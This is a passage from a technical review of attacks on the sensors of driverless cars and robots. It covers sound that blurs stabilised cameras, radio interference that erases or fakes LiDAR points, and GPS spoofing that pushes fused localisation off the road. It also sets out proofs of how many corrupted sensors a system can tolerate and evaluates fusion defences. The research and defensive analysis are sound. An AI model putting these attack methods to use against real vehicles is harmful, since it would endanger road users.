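Many cameras have a stabiliser that corrects for shaking. It uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation through the movement of tiny masses. Sound at the right pitch can shake these masses while the camera is still. The stabiliser then compensates for movement that did not happen, which blurs the image.

Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, used this effect to hide objects, create false ones and change how a detector labels them. The attacker needs a camera of the same model to study, as well as the detector's outputs and confidence scores, but not its internal parameters. In a first test, the researchers blurred driving photographs with image-editing software and gave them to YOLO V3, a widely used detector. Its confidence in one car fell from 0.997 to 0.919 with slight blur, and with medium blur it no longer found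 the car. In another picture, slight blur made it report a person, with a confidence of 0.902, where it had previously found nothing. The researchers went on to evaluate the attack on four academic detectors and the one in Apollo. (Blur of this kind also harmed the camera-radar models that Zhou and colleagues tested.)

The stabiliser's design assumes that the inertial sensors measure the camera's own movement. Training a detector on blurred images might make it more tolerant of blur, but cannot restore details that the blur has removed.

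Leaving out the stabiliser doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) reports that audible or nearly audible sound can vibrate the camera itself, causing enough blur and distortion to degrade YOLOv11, a newer detector. The experiments tested only one camera model, which had no dedicated stabiliser, and kept the sound source in a fixed position.

### Electromagnetic interference inside a LiDAR

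A LiDAR calculates the distance $R$ to an object from the time $t$ that a light pulse takes to travel there and back. With $c$ for the speed of light,

$$R = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

An error of one nanosecond in $t$ changes the measured distance by 15 cm, so even a slight distortion of the returning pulse matters. The sensor converts the pulse into a weak electrical signal, and the wiring that carries this signal to the amplifier can also act as an aerial.

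Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, tested five commercial LiDARs and produced four effects by directing radio waves at them.

| Effect | How the interference gets in | LiDARs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Distance errors of up to about 10 cm | receiving circuit | 4 of 5 |
| Points vanish or move by more than a metre | receiving circuit or monitoring sensors | 5 of 5 |
| The LiDAR shuts down until somebody restarts it | sensor that checks the motor | 2 of 5 |
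| False points at chosen positions | receiving circuit | 2 of 2 tested |

For safety, monitoring sensors check the LiDAR's temperature, voltage and motor so that a faulty unit can discard its data or switch itself off. During one attack, a thermometer that should have read about 40 °C gave values between −200 and 150 °C. The researchers concluded that the LiDAR then treated its correct measurements as invalid.

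They supported this explanation by slowly weakening the interference. The missing points should return gradually if the interference was swamping the receiving circuit, but all at once if it was triggering the fault check, when the false readings fell back within the permitted range. Both patterns occurred, depending on the signal, so both routes probably exist. A better object detector would not help in either case, because the missing points never reach it.

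The researchers also tried to hide their own car from a LiDAR on a moving vehicle. They succeeded in 87.2% of 500 frames while driving close to it and in 83.5% of 200 frames from the roadside. The detector in these tests used only LiDAR, so the results do not show that a system with a working camera would have missed the car.

Three camera-LiDAR models generally held up better than two LiDAR-only models against simulated distance errors, but the test was mild. All five models kept more than 92% of their average precision even with errors of up to 10 cm, and the errors were random rather than worst-case.

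### False satellite signals and fused localisation

Some attacks use the kind of signal a sensor was built to detect, but send it from a source the designers did not expect. *GhostImage* (2020) describes how projected light can add false patterns to a camera's image through lens flare and automatic exposure control. The attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time, depending on the distance. Spoofing exploits a similar weakness in satellite navigation. Civilian GPS signals carried no proof of who sent them, so a receiver could lock onto a stronger false signal and calculate a position chosen by the attacker.

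Many driverless cars estimate their position by combining satellite positioning, inertial sensors and LiDAR scans matched to a stored map. Engineers generally expected this to defeat spoofing, because the satellite receiver alone can't determine the estimate. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested that expectation on Apollo's localisation software.

The software uses a Kalman filter, which weighs each new reading by its uncertainty. Let $x$ be the current estimate of the car's sideways position, with variance $P$, and let $z$ be a new reading with variance $R$. In one dimension, the new estimate is

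$$\hat{x} = x + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(z-x)$$

A common safeguard rejects a reading $z$ as an outlier if $(z-x)^2/(P+R)$ is above 3.84. An attacker must keep each false reading close enough to $x$ to pass this test, but the allowed distance and the weight given to the reading both grow with $P$.

Suppose the estimate is initially correct, and satellite and LiDAR readings each have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The table shows how one false satellite reading can affect the estimate.

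| Standard deviation of the estimate | Largest shift | Next LiDAR reading, if correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.8 cm | accepted |
| 20 cm | 35 cm | rejected as an outlier |

In the second case, the safeguard excludes the sensor that is reading correctly, because it checks each reading against the current estimate, which the attacker has already shifted.

(The numbers are invented, and the real filter also tracks speed and direction.) Shen and colleagues found the same effect in Apollo, where it took several false readings. They searched a recorded drive for the most harmful sequence of false positions at each moment. About three-quarters of the sequences moved the estimate by less than 0.9 metres, the distance needed to push the car off a local road. But 14% moved it by more than two metres, and later in those sequences the filter rejected the LiDAR positions. In a simulated drive without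 sensor noise, no sequence moved the estimate by more than 8 cm. Ordinary noise and inaccurate map matching had made the larger shifts possible by making the filter less certain.

Shen and colleagues then designed an attack that waits for such a period. They tested it on six recorded drives, starting it at every possible moment and letting it run for a couple of minutes. With the best settings for each drive, it moved the estimate far enough to send the car off the road in at least 97% of cases and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3%. On one of the drives, random false positions did so in only 3.7% and 0.2% of cases, respectively, so an engineer who tested the fusion with random spoofing would have judged it almost completely secure.

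The researchers found the best settings by trying them all on the same drives. With settings chosen beforehand, average success fell to 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the opposite lane. They also inserted the false positions in software instead of transmitting signals to a car. But five of the six drives lacked a suitable map, so the researchers gave the filter error-free LiDAR positions, which should have made the attack harder.

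The added sensors made spoofing harder most of the time. But the filter is designed on the assumption that a reading far from the estimate is probably wrong, and this assumption fails once the attacker has moved the estimate.

### The routes that come with a new sensor

Li and colleagues organise their review around the idea that every capability added to a robot or vehicle brings new vulnerabilities. For example, a LiDAR improves a car's distance measurements, but radio waves can disturb its receiving circuit, thermometer and motor sensor. A stabiliser sharpens a camera's images, but sound can interfere with it and blur them.

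A designer who counts one camera and one LiDAR as two sensors therefore leaves out several supporting sensors that can disable them. These supporting sensors don't detect pedestrians, so they can't help confirm what is in the road. They can also create common causes of failure. Sugawara and colleagues cite earlier work that used sound against a system combining accelerometers, gyroscopes and magnetometers. None of the studies above tested whether one source of sound or radio waves could disturb a car's camera and LiDAR together.

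A new way to attack one sensor doesn't necessarily make the whole system easier to attack. If radio waves erase a car from the LiDAR data but the camera still detects it, whether the system detects the car depends on how it fuses the conflicting data.

### Which weaknesses have designers repaired?

The clearest sign of progress is that only two LiDARs shut down, both older models. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that newer LiDARs handle serious faults better. The successor to one of those two models stayed on, but it still lost points and gave wrong distances. Another LiDAR showed no distance errors, probably because its receiving circuit was better protected, but it also lost points. These results are evidence of partial repairs, though they come from a sample of only five LiDARs.

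All commercial LiDARs go through strict tests for electromagnetic interference before sale. These tests did not prevent the attacks, and the researchers suggest updating the standards. They also recommend better shielding, filters, and circuits that subtract interference common to two wires, but these would make a LiDAR more complex and expensive.

By 2020, some microphone manufacturers were covering the chip with opaque resin, but that blocks only one of the two effects. Sugawara and colleagues proposed a barrier that blocks direct light but lets sound bend around it, though they did not test a device with one. The 2026 experiments show that sound was still a problem for at least one camera model.

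### Distance, motion and use outside the laboratory

Critics can reasonably argue that these demonstrations overstate the danger, because small changes in conditions can stop an attack. On one smart speaker, 39 of 40 commands injected by light succeeded at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres, and none at 27 metres. The light also needs a clear line of sight. Phones responded only within 5 to 10 metres, and they are harder to aim at because their owners carry them around.

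The limits are tighter on the road. The LiDAR attack on a moving vehicle worked within about four metres, at less than 10 km/h, and the shutdowns worked only within half a metre. Nobody tested the LiDAR attack on a commercial driverless car, which would have other sensors and safety measures. Sound is also hard to control precisely. *TPatch* (2024), which combines a printed patch with blur caused by sound, notes that a chosen blur may be difficult to produce in the real world, so it uses only blurs that are easier to create.

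Particular researchers achieved these distances, and a better-equipped attacker might exceed them. Cost may not be much of an obstacle. Jin and colleagues first used expensive laboratory instruments, but then reproduced three of the four effects on one LiDAR for $168. Khan and colleagues also criticise the field for evaluating attacks over short periods. Short tests could overstate the danger, because a car might recover from a brief error, or understate it, because a persistent attacker could wait for a better opportunity.

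These studies cite evidence of use outside research only for satellite spoofing, while those on sound, light and electromagnetic interference describe only experiments. An investigation mentioned by Shen and colleagues counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ships' systems in Russia from 2016. The count is several years old and covers ships, not cars with fused localisation.

The objection is therefore strong against attacks that aim sound or radio waves at moving cars, and weaker against those that aim light at a smart speaker that stays beside a window. Spoofing a satellite receiver is an established practice, but the evidence that it can make a car with fused localisation leave its lane comes from recorded drives and simulation.

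## Does the number of sensors matter? What can and cannot be proved

An experiment can show that one attack works on one system, but not whether enough sensors would stop every attack of a given kind. Control engineers have proved exact answers for systems much simpler than a neural detector. In these proofs, the total number of sensors matters less than how many of them can check the same fact.

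### The median and its limit

Suppose five sensors measure the distance to a pedestrian 30 metres away. Three report 29.8, 30.0 and 30.3 metres, and an attacker makes the other two report 100 metres. The mean is 58 metres. The median, the middle value of the sorted reports, is 30.3 metres and stays there no matter how far the attacker raises the false reports.

The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half of all the reports are false. To push it above every honest report, an attacker would have to fill at least half of the sorted list with false reports. An attacker who controls three of the five sensors can do this and set the median to any value.

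An attacker who controls fewer than half the sensors can still move the median within the range of the unaltered readings. If the noise has a standard deviation of one metre and two of five sensors falsely report huge distances, the median becomes the largest of the three unaltered readings, which is about 85 cm too high on average. With 25 sensors, two such false reports shift the median by only about 11 cm. Without an attack, the median's error is about 25% larger than the mean's when there are many sensors with normally distributed noise.

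### How many liars a linear system can tolerate

A car has to estimate several quantities that change over time, and many sensors measure only some of them. In their 2012 paper on control systems, Fawzi and colleagues worked out exactly how many corrupted sensors such a system can tolerate if it is linear and free of noise. The state $x$ is the list of quantities to estimate, and

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t \qquad y_t = C\,x_t + e_t$$

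The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and $C$ describes what each of the $p$ sensors measures. The designer knows both. The list $y_t$ contains the sensors' reports, and $e_t$ contains the attacker's changes to them, which are zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can be any numbers for a corrupted one. The attacker may corrupt any $q$ sensors but corrupts the same ones at every step.

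Let $z$ be the difference between two possible states. It shows up in a sensor if that sensor's honest reports would differ between the two states at some point in the recording. A method that corrects every attack on $q$ sensors exists exactly when every nonzero difference shows up in more than $2q$ sensors. For a recording of $T$ steps, with $\text{supp}$ for the set of sensors whose entries are not zero, the condition is

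$$\left|\,\text{supp}(Cz)\cup\text{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup\text{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\right| > 2q \quad\text{for every } z\ne 0$$

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that only $2q$ sensors give different readings in states $a$ and $b$. Divide these into two groups of $q$. One group reports what it would measure in state $a$, and the other reports what it would measure in state $b$. The remaining sensors report the same readings in either state. The data then fit two explanations: the state is $a$ and the second group is corrupted, or the state is $b$ and the first group is corrupted. Each explanation requires only $q$ corrupted sensors, so no method can always pick the right one.

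The condition is also sufficient. If two states can each produce the same data with at most $q$ corrupted sensors, any sensor that is uncorrupted in both cases gives the same reading in both states. The two states therefore differ in the readings of at most $2q$ sensors. If every pair of states differs in more than $2q$, only one state fits the data.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker produces the false readings, so it covers lasers, printed patches and methods nobody has invented yet. But the designer still has to foresee how many sensors an attack will corrupt. A single object that misleads both a camera and a LiDAR corrupts two sensors.

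A system can only tolerate attacks on fewer than half of its sensors. If the state has $n$ quantities, readings after the first $n$ never raise the number of attacked sensors it can tolerate. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all choices of $A$ and $C$ reach the highest possible tolerance. But "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries. A real system may not reach that tolerance, because many of its entries are exactly zero where a sensor doesn't respond to a quantity at all.

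### Counting the sensors that see the disputed fact

If each of five sensors reveals the whole state, any two different states give different readings on all five. Five is more than twice two but less than twice three, so the system can correct two corrupted sensors but not three. A system with ten sensors can't correct even one corrupted sensor if only two of the ten measure the relevant quantity. For example, suppose a car has ten sensors, and only two of them, both cameras, can see a traffic light. If one camera reports red and the other green, the other eight sensors provide no information about which is right.

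The system can at least notice the contradiction. In *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks*, Chong and Kuijper (2016) define a system's security index as the smallest number of sensors whose readings can differ between two different behaviors of the system. An attack on fewer sensors than the index is always detectable, and an attack on fewer than half that number is correctable. The table applies these limits to a single fact.

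| Sensors that see the fact | Liars the system can correct | Liars it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 9 |

Detection may be enough if the system has a safe response, such as stopping when the two cameras show different colors for the traffic light. But an attacker who controls both cameras can make them both show green, leaving no mismatch for the system to detect.

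A sensor can also measure a quantity indirectly. Suppose a car moves at constant speed, three of its sensors measure position, and four measure speed. Two successive positions reveal the speed, so a difference in speed shows up in all seven sensors, and the system can determine the speed even if three of them give false readings. But the speed sensors give the same readings for two cars at different positions moving at the same speed. A difference in position therefore shows up in only three sensors, and the system can correct only one false position sensor, no matter how many speed sensors are added.

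A designer can sometimes raise the tolerance without adding a sensor. Suppose a local controller adjusts the car's speed according to its position. The speed readings then carry information about position, every difference shows up in all seven sensors, and the tolerance for position rises from one corrupted sensor to three. Fawzi and colleagues proved a general version of this result for systems whose state the controller can fully steer. The local controller must have readings the attacker can't alter, as when the attacker can change only the data sent to a remote monitoring centre, so the result doesn't help a car whose own controller depends on the attacked sensors.

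The best method for finding the right answer looks for the smallest set of sensors giving false readings that would explain the data, and no known algorithm does this quickly for every large system. Even calculating how many such sensors a given system tolerates can require checking $2^p$ combinations for $p$ sensors, which is about a million for 20 sensors.

A faster method chooses the state that minimises the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and expected reports. When all sensors measure the same quantity, this gives the median. Otherwise, it may tolerate fewer false reports than the best method. Suppose four sensors are built to report a distance and a fifth to report ten times that distance. The best method can still correct two false reports, but the faster one fails if only the fifth report is false, because that report counts ten times as much as each of the others.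 Dividing it by ten first would fix this. The faster method here resembles a fusion model that gives one modality too much weight.

Noise weakens the guarantee further, because a small lie can hide in it. Luo, Pajic and Zavlanos (2019), in *An Optimal Graph-Search Method for Secure State Estimation*, proved that their method identifies exactly the attacked sensors if the attack on each exceeds a threshold. Apart from a small term for numerical accuracy, the threshold is

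$$\frac{2\,\bar{w}}{\sqrt{1-\Delta}}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is a limit on the total noise and $\Delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the estimate can depend on a few sensors. At $\Delta = 0.75$, the threshold is four times the noise limit, and at $\Delta = 0.99$ it is 20 times. Lies below the threshold may escape, and the method may also blame honest sensors.

### When half or more of the sensors are corrupted

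An attacker who corrupts five of ten sensors can make those five match the same false state. The theorem then rules out guaranteeing a single correct answer, even if every sensor reveals the whole state. Later researchers have obtained weaker guarantees by accepting several possible answers or by adding conditions that limit what the attacker does.

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, describe what remains possible. A system is observable if its sensors' reports determine the whole state when nobody attacks. With up to $q$ corrupted sensors, there are three cases:

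| The system stays observable after losing | Possible states left by an attack |
|---|---|
| any $2q$ sensors | one |
| any $q$ sensors, but not any $2q$ | a finite number, more than one for some attacks |
| not even any $q$ sensors | infinitely many, for some attacks |

The car with three position sensors shows all three cases. If one sensor gives a false reading, only one position is possible. If two do, a finite number of positions remain possible, and if all three do, the car could be anywhere.

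*Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) turns the several answers into a practical method that also handles noise. It guarantees that the true state lies somewhere in the set it calculates, under these conditions:

- The attacker corrupts at most $q$ of the $p$ sensors at any time, with $q \le p-1$. The designer knows $q$ but not which sensors are corrupted, and the attacker can switch between them.
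- There is a number $c \le p-q$ such that every group of $c$ sensors makes the system observable.
- The designer knows a bounded set that contains the initial state.
- The designer knows limits on the noise in the sensors and in the system's own movement.

If all sensors but one may be corrupted, $c$ must be 1, so each sensor alone must reveal the whole state. The method therefore does not help when only some of the sensors can see a traffic light.

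In a small example from the paper, three sensors measure a number whose true value is 4, with noise of up to 0.1. The previous step established that the value lies between −20 and 20. The attacker makes two sensors report −6.00 and −6.02, and the honest one reports 3.93. The median is −6.00, which is wrong. The set-based method gives two possible ranges, −6.12 to −5.90 and 3.83 to 4.03. If the only safety requirement is that the value stay below 10, both ranges meet it, so safety is proved without identifying the honest sensor. If the value must stay above −5, only the second range meets the requirement, so the method can't determine whether the system has already failed.

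The attacker's false reports must also be plausible, because the method discards any report that doesn't fit the range from −20 to 20. This protection comes from the model of how the system moves and would work with a single sensor. A patient attacker can still keep adding false possibilities, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially over time.

A controller can try to choose an action that is safe for every possible state. If the sensor readings leave it unclear whether an obstacle is 20 or 60 metres ahead of a car, braking is safe either way. If they leave it unclear whether the car is about to leave the road on the left or the right, there may be no safe steering command. Tan and colleagues found conditions under which a safe action exists whatever the attacker does. The attacker must corrupt fewer than half of the sensors, and the system must remain observable after losing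 any $q$ of them. If some group of $p-2q$ sensors can't distinguish two states, the difference between those states must not affect safety, now or later. The controls must also be able to enforce the safety limit. The controller therefore doesn't need complete information about the state, but enough sensors must detect the facts that safety depends on.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, extended the approach to sensors with limited noise and tested it on a drone. The drone had two readings each of its position and speed in two directions, so it could not correct a single false position reading. They report that it still stayed safe under sensor attacks in simulation and in hardware tests. If no command was safe for every possible state, the drone received the command to stop moving, which is reasonable for a drone but not always for a car on a motorway. Calculating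 the possible states can also be slow. One method described in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) checks every combination of attacked sensors, and there are 184,756 combinations if ten of 20 sensors are attacked.

In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (April 2025), Liu claimed that a system can recover a single, exact state with more than half of its sensors corrupted. Both of his methods assume no noise and a fixed set of attacked sensors.

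- Matching answers: the system must stay observable after losing any $q+1$ sensors, and must have at least $q+2$. It leaves out each possible group of $q+1$ sensors in turn and calculates a state from the rest. The true state appears at least $p-q$ times. The method works unless the attacker makes at least $p-q$ of the answers agree on the same false state.
- Matching movement: the system must stay observable after losing any $q$ sensors. It leaves out each possible group of $q$ sensors and keeps only the answers that change over time as the matrix $A$ predicts. The method works unless a false answer does so too.

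In one of Liu's examples, four of six sensors were corrupted and both methods recovered the state exactly. But Liu generated the false readings from preset formulas, such as a large number multiplied by a sine. An attacker who knows $A$ and $C$ can simulate a false state and make the four corrupted sensors report what they would measure in that state. The first method, which here calculates one answer from each sensor, then gets the false state four times and the true state twice. Both appear often enough to qualify. The false state also moves as $A$ predicts, so the second method can't exclude it.

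Liu calls the earlier limit of fewer than half of the sensors corrupted too conservative, which conflicts with the proof by Fawzi and colleagues. He showed that the true state is among the answers his methods calculate, but a system still has to choose the right one. His paper also includes a counting test that guarantees success against any attack if the true state accounts for more than half of the answers. Simple arithmetic shows that this guarantee is never available once half of the sensors are corrupted. His argument is stronger against attackers who don't know the system, because they would need luck to make several false readings consistent. But it assumes the attacker's knowledge is limited, whereas the 2012 theorem allows an attacker who knows everything.

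### What does not carry over to neural networks

The negative half of the theorem does not require the system to be linear or described by equations. If the same data could come from two different scenes, with equally many corrupted sensors in each case, no neural network can always choose the correct scene, regardless of its training. The positive half, which guarantees a correct answer when few enough sensors are corrupted, is much harder to extend to neural networks.

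It requires the designer to know what every sensor would report in every state. Nobody has an exact equation that gives the camera image for every possible pedestrian, street and kind of weather. In a linear system, a given difference between two states shows up in the same sensors whatever the states are. But a camera may show the difference between a pedestrian and an empty road in daylight and not at night, so designers would also have to check every pair of scenes.

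Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha (2020), in *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks*, extended part of the positive result to nonlinear systems described by known equations. With $p$ sensors, of which up to $q$ are attacked, they require $p > 2q$ and a suitable estimator for every group of at least $p-2q$ sensors. Each estimator's error must shrink to zero when there is no attack, and under attack it must stay within a bound that depends on the size of the false data. With five sensors and up to two attacked, their method runs ten estimators on groups of three sensors and five on single sensors, then picks the group of three whose estimate agrees best with the estimates from its individual sensors. They proved that these conditions are sufficient but did not prove that they are necessary.

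A neural detector doesn't meet the conditions for the exact guarantee, because its error doesn't shrink to zero on clean data. Even an uncompromised detector sometimes misses a pedestrian, and its wrong vote then adds to the attacker's. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, and the system goes by the majority. Without an attack, it misses 2.8%. If an attacker makes one detector miss every pedestrian, the system misses 19%, which is worse than a single uncompromised detector. With seven detectors, one of them compromised, it misses 1.6%. More sensors help in this model too, but they no longer give an exact guarantee, and misses in real traffic are unlikely to be independent.

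It is also unclear what to count as a sensor. The median needs separate reports, which feature-level fusion doesn't provide. Six cameras that share one network may count as only one sensor. The guarantee for certified neural fusion therefore has to be defined in terms of the inputs an attacker can change.

### The claim, premise by premise

For a particular system, the claim that an attack can succeed whatever the number of sensors rests on four premises:

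1. The attacker can corrupt some sensor.
2. Fusion passes the error on to the result.
3. Any added sensor shares the weakness or doesn't see the disputed fact.
4. No defence covers the attack.

Attackers can corrupt some sensors. Researchers have done it physically with cameras, LiDARs and microphones, and satellite spoofing happens outside the laboratory. The best objection is that attackers may have less control than the theorems assume. The theorems allow a corrupted sensor to report any number, but radio interference shifted most LiDARs' distances by only about 10 cm, except when it made points disappear or move further. A 10 cm error in one of five distance readings moves even the mean by only 2 cm. There is good evidence that attackers can cause some harmful change, but much less that they can choose any reading at any range.

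The premise that fusion passes errors on is true of many existing neural models, including the undefended three-modality models that Yang, Lin and colleagues tested. It is not true of fusion in general. Designers can choose a rule such as the median, which limits the influence of each sensor, although they may lose some accuracy.

The premise about added sensors is the hardest to defend, because it covers every sensor a designer could add. The altered traffic cone and the object that hid a car from three sensors show that very different sensors can share a weakness, but not that all possible sensors do. A designer can also look for a sensor that detects the same fact in a different way. For example, if a traffic light transmitted its colour by radio, a misleading pattern in the camera image could not alter that signal. The premise is plausible for many existing cars, but nobody has shown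 that it must hold.

The 2012 theorem is the strongest reply to the claim that no defence covers the attack, because it covers every way a corrupted sensor can give false readings, including ways nobody has thought of. But a designer who planned for two corrupted sensors may face a new signal that corrupts three. The attacker may also bypass the sensors and plant a weakness in the training data. A defence may well cover a particular attack, even though none covers every attack.

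The argument depends mostly on the premise about added sensors. If the attacker corrupts at least half of the sensors that see the fact, and can make their reports consistent, no fusion rule based only on those reports can guarantee the right answer. If the attacker corrupts fewer than half, the argument holds only if the designer chose a poor fusion rule or left some other weakness open.

### The three readings of the claim

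The claim that an attacker can defeat every system is false for an attacker with limited resources. In a noise-free linear model with five sensors that each reveal the whole state, an attacker who can corrupt only two of them will fail. This counterexample doesn't prove that any real car is secure. The claim is trivially true for an attacker who controls every sensor, because such an attacker can show the system a complete false world.

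No number of sensors by itself guarantees protection against attack, and this is easy to prove. For any number, a designer could build a system in which only one sensor detects the decisive fact, so an attacker who controls that sensor can defeat the system. Such systems are common. For example, the nuScenes car has twelve sensors, but a traffic light straight ahead appears in only one of them.

Adding sensors can force an attacker to falsify more of them. When two sensors observe a fact, falsifying one is enough to make the right answer unrecoverable. With three, the attacker must falsify two, and with five, three. But some additions don't raise this number, even when the new sensor observes the fact. With four such sensors, the attacker still needs to falsify only two to create a tie, although avoiding detection now requires falsifying all four instead of three.

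The measure here is the number of sensors an attacker must deceive, and the money an attack costs may not rise with that number. If one printed texture misleads every camera that sees it, deceiving five cameras costs no more than deceiving one. Adding a radar makes it more expensive to fake the speed of an approaching car if the attacker needs separate equipment to deceive the radar, but it doesn't make it more expensive to fake a green light.

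## Defences that compare sensors, and attacks they were not built for

The median works when every sensor reports the same quantity, but a feature-level detector merges long lists of learned features with no common scale, so it has no comparable values to sort. Some researchers have therefore trained networks to compare the features and give less weight to an input that doesn't fit the others. Other defences change how a model learns from each modality, prove a limit on what an attack can do, or check the result against how real objects behave.

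### Leaving out the odd one

Yang, Lin and colleagues designed odd-one-out fusion for the three-modality models that their own single-source attacks had defeated. It keeps the trained network that extracts features from each modality and replaces only the fusion stage. With $k$ modalities, the new stage works as follows.

1. The existing networks turn the inputs into features $z_1,\dots,z_k$.
2. A comparison network $o$ reads all the features and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. There is one for each modality being the odd one out, and one for all of them agreeing.
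3. Small fusion networks $e_1,\dots,e_k$ each combine all the modalities except one, and $e_{k+1}$ combines them all.
4. The probabilities serve as weights for the results:

$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i(z)\,e_i(z)$$

If the comparison network gives the camera a probability of 0.95, the combination that leaves out the camera supplies 95% of the output.

During training, the method uses PGD to attack each modality in turn, computing each attack against the whole defended model. It trains the comparison network to identify the attacked modality and the fusion networks to give the right answer despite the attack. The comparison network also trains on clean examples to learn what the modalities look like when they agree.

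The table shows the results under attack. "Identified" is how often the comparison network picked out the attacked modality. The last column comes from a separate model trained without that modality.

| Task | Attacked modality | Identified | Odd-one-out fusion | Without that modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (accuracy) | images | 73.4% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| | motion between frames | 88.6% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
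| | sound | 84.7% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars (average precision) | camera image | 93.5% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| | depth from LiDAR | 98.2% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| | depth from stereo cameras | 98.0% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Positive or negative (accuracy) | sound | 95.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| | video | 91.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| | text | 86.4% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

The undefended models had scored 0% on actions and below 15% on cars, so the defence recovered most of the accuracy a designer could gain by knowing which input to ignore. On clean data, accuracy rose slightly on actions and movie reviews. Accuracy on cars fell from 93.5% to 90.6%, which was within the variation between test splits.

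Comparing modalities worked best where they overlapped most. The car detector reaches an average precision of 87% to 93% with any one of its three inputs. In the kitchen videos, actions are recognised with at most 19% accuracy from any single modality and 30.2% from all three together, so two inputs can differ without either being false.

The researchers also tried a version with a random comparison network to test whether the comparison mattered. It got 0.0% of the actions right under attack, and its average precision for cars was between 1% and 18%. But on the movie reviews, the random version still reached 74.5% with the sound under attack, 61.7% with the video and 63.0% with the text. Most of the improvement on that task apparently came from training on attacked inputs rather than from identifying the input that didn't match the others.

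### Attacks beyond the training conditions

The attacker in these tests knew the whole defended model, including the comparison network, which makes the results much stronger than a test with old attack images would. But the search took only ten steps, and a longer search or a larger budget could lower the scores. The weighted sum may also leave an opening. Suppose the combination without the camera gives a pedestrian a score of +4, and the attacker pushes the other combinations to −100. With 95% of the weight on the right combination, the total is

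$$0.95\times 4 - 0.05\times 100 = -1.2$$

and the pedestrian disappears. Using only the most probable combination would close this gap, but every wrong identification would then take full effect. The paper doesn't report how large such scores can get.

Yang, Lin and colleagues also tried other attacks on the kitchen videos. The defended model kept 24.5% to 27.1% accuracy against an attack designed using only a model of the targeted modality, which is easier to resist. It kept 20.8% to 23.5% when the attacker changed the extracted features directly, and 17.5% to 27.7% when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong action. These may not be tests on unforeseen attacks. In the last two, the defended models' clean scores differ slightly from those in the main experiment, while the undefended models' clean scores are identical, probably because the researchers retrained the defence on each of these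 attacks.

The tests did not include a coordinated attack. The comparison network has outputs for zero or one false modality, but none for two. If an attacker makes both the camera and the LiDAR show an empty road, the radar will disagree with them, and the defence would probably discard the radar, the only correct input. A designer could add fusion networks that leave out two or more inputs, but the majority limits would still apply, and the number of networks grows quickly. Twelve sensors need 13 combinations to cover one false sensor and 1,586 to cover up to five.

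### Training that balances the modalities

Yang, Wei and colleagues try to remove the imbalance that makes one modality easier to attack. Their training method first enlarges the margin of the less reliable modality, then adjusts the weights to raise the guaranteed lower bound on the smallest change that can fool the model. A constraint on each modality's part of the classifier keeps the two adjustments from interfering. They report substantial gains on three datasets, against attacks on one modality and on both.

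The best balance depends on which attack the designer expects. If the attacker can change both modalities, the bound becomes the lead of the correct class divided by $\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2+(c_2\tau_2)^2}$, where $c$ is a modality's weight and $\tau$ its sensitivity. For the earlier example, with margins of 1 and sensitivities of 4 and 1, this gives:

| Weights | Weakest single-source bound | Bound for a joint attack |
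|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 16 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

The weights that protect best against a single-source attack are not the best against a joint one, although both balanced versions are far better than the original. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a similar bound for decision-level fusion of two modalities and also concludes that larger margins in the separate modalities make the fused result more robust.

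Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, estimate how exposed each modality is and use the estimate for both attack and defence. For the features $x_m$ of modality $m$, the estimate is

$$v_m = \|\nabla_{x_m}L\|\cdot\|x_m\|$$

which approximates how much the loss rises if an attacker changes those features by a given percentage. Their attack spends more of a shared budget on modalities with a high $v_m$. Their defence adds the sizes of all the gradients to the loss during adversarial training, so the model learns to respond less sharply to its most exposed inputs.

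The table gives the share of examples that a model classified correctly both before and after a PGD attack on all its modalities, at the stronger of the two strengths tested. It covers one of the four adversarial training methods to which the researchers added their defence.

| Dataset | Equal budgets: without, with the defence | Budget on weak modalities: without, with the defence |
|---|---|---|
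| CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) | 61.7%, 65.6% | 53.6%, 58.2% |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 41.2%, 59.6% | 35.8%, 58.0% |
| AVMNIST (spoken and written digits) | 1.2%, 5.7% | 0.4%, 0.8% |

This is direct evidence that the defence helps against a joint attack, even one that concentrates on the weakest modality. Accuracy can still remain low, however. On the digits, the model with the defence got fewer than 1% of examples right under the concentrated attack, or 8.5% with another training method. None of these attacks was designed to make the modalities agree on the same false content.

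The attacks in the table changed the features after extraction, whereas a real attacker changes the inputs. When the researchers attacked the inputs of the sentiment models instead, accuracy ranged from 9.6% to 53.7%, depending on the training method. They did not report results for ordinary adversarial training in the same test, so the test doesn't show whether the defence helped. Some of the altered inputs may also have been impossible for a real sensor to produce.

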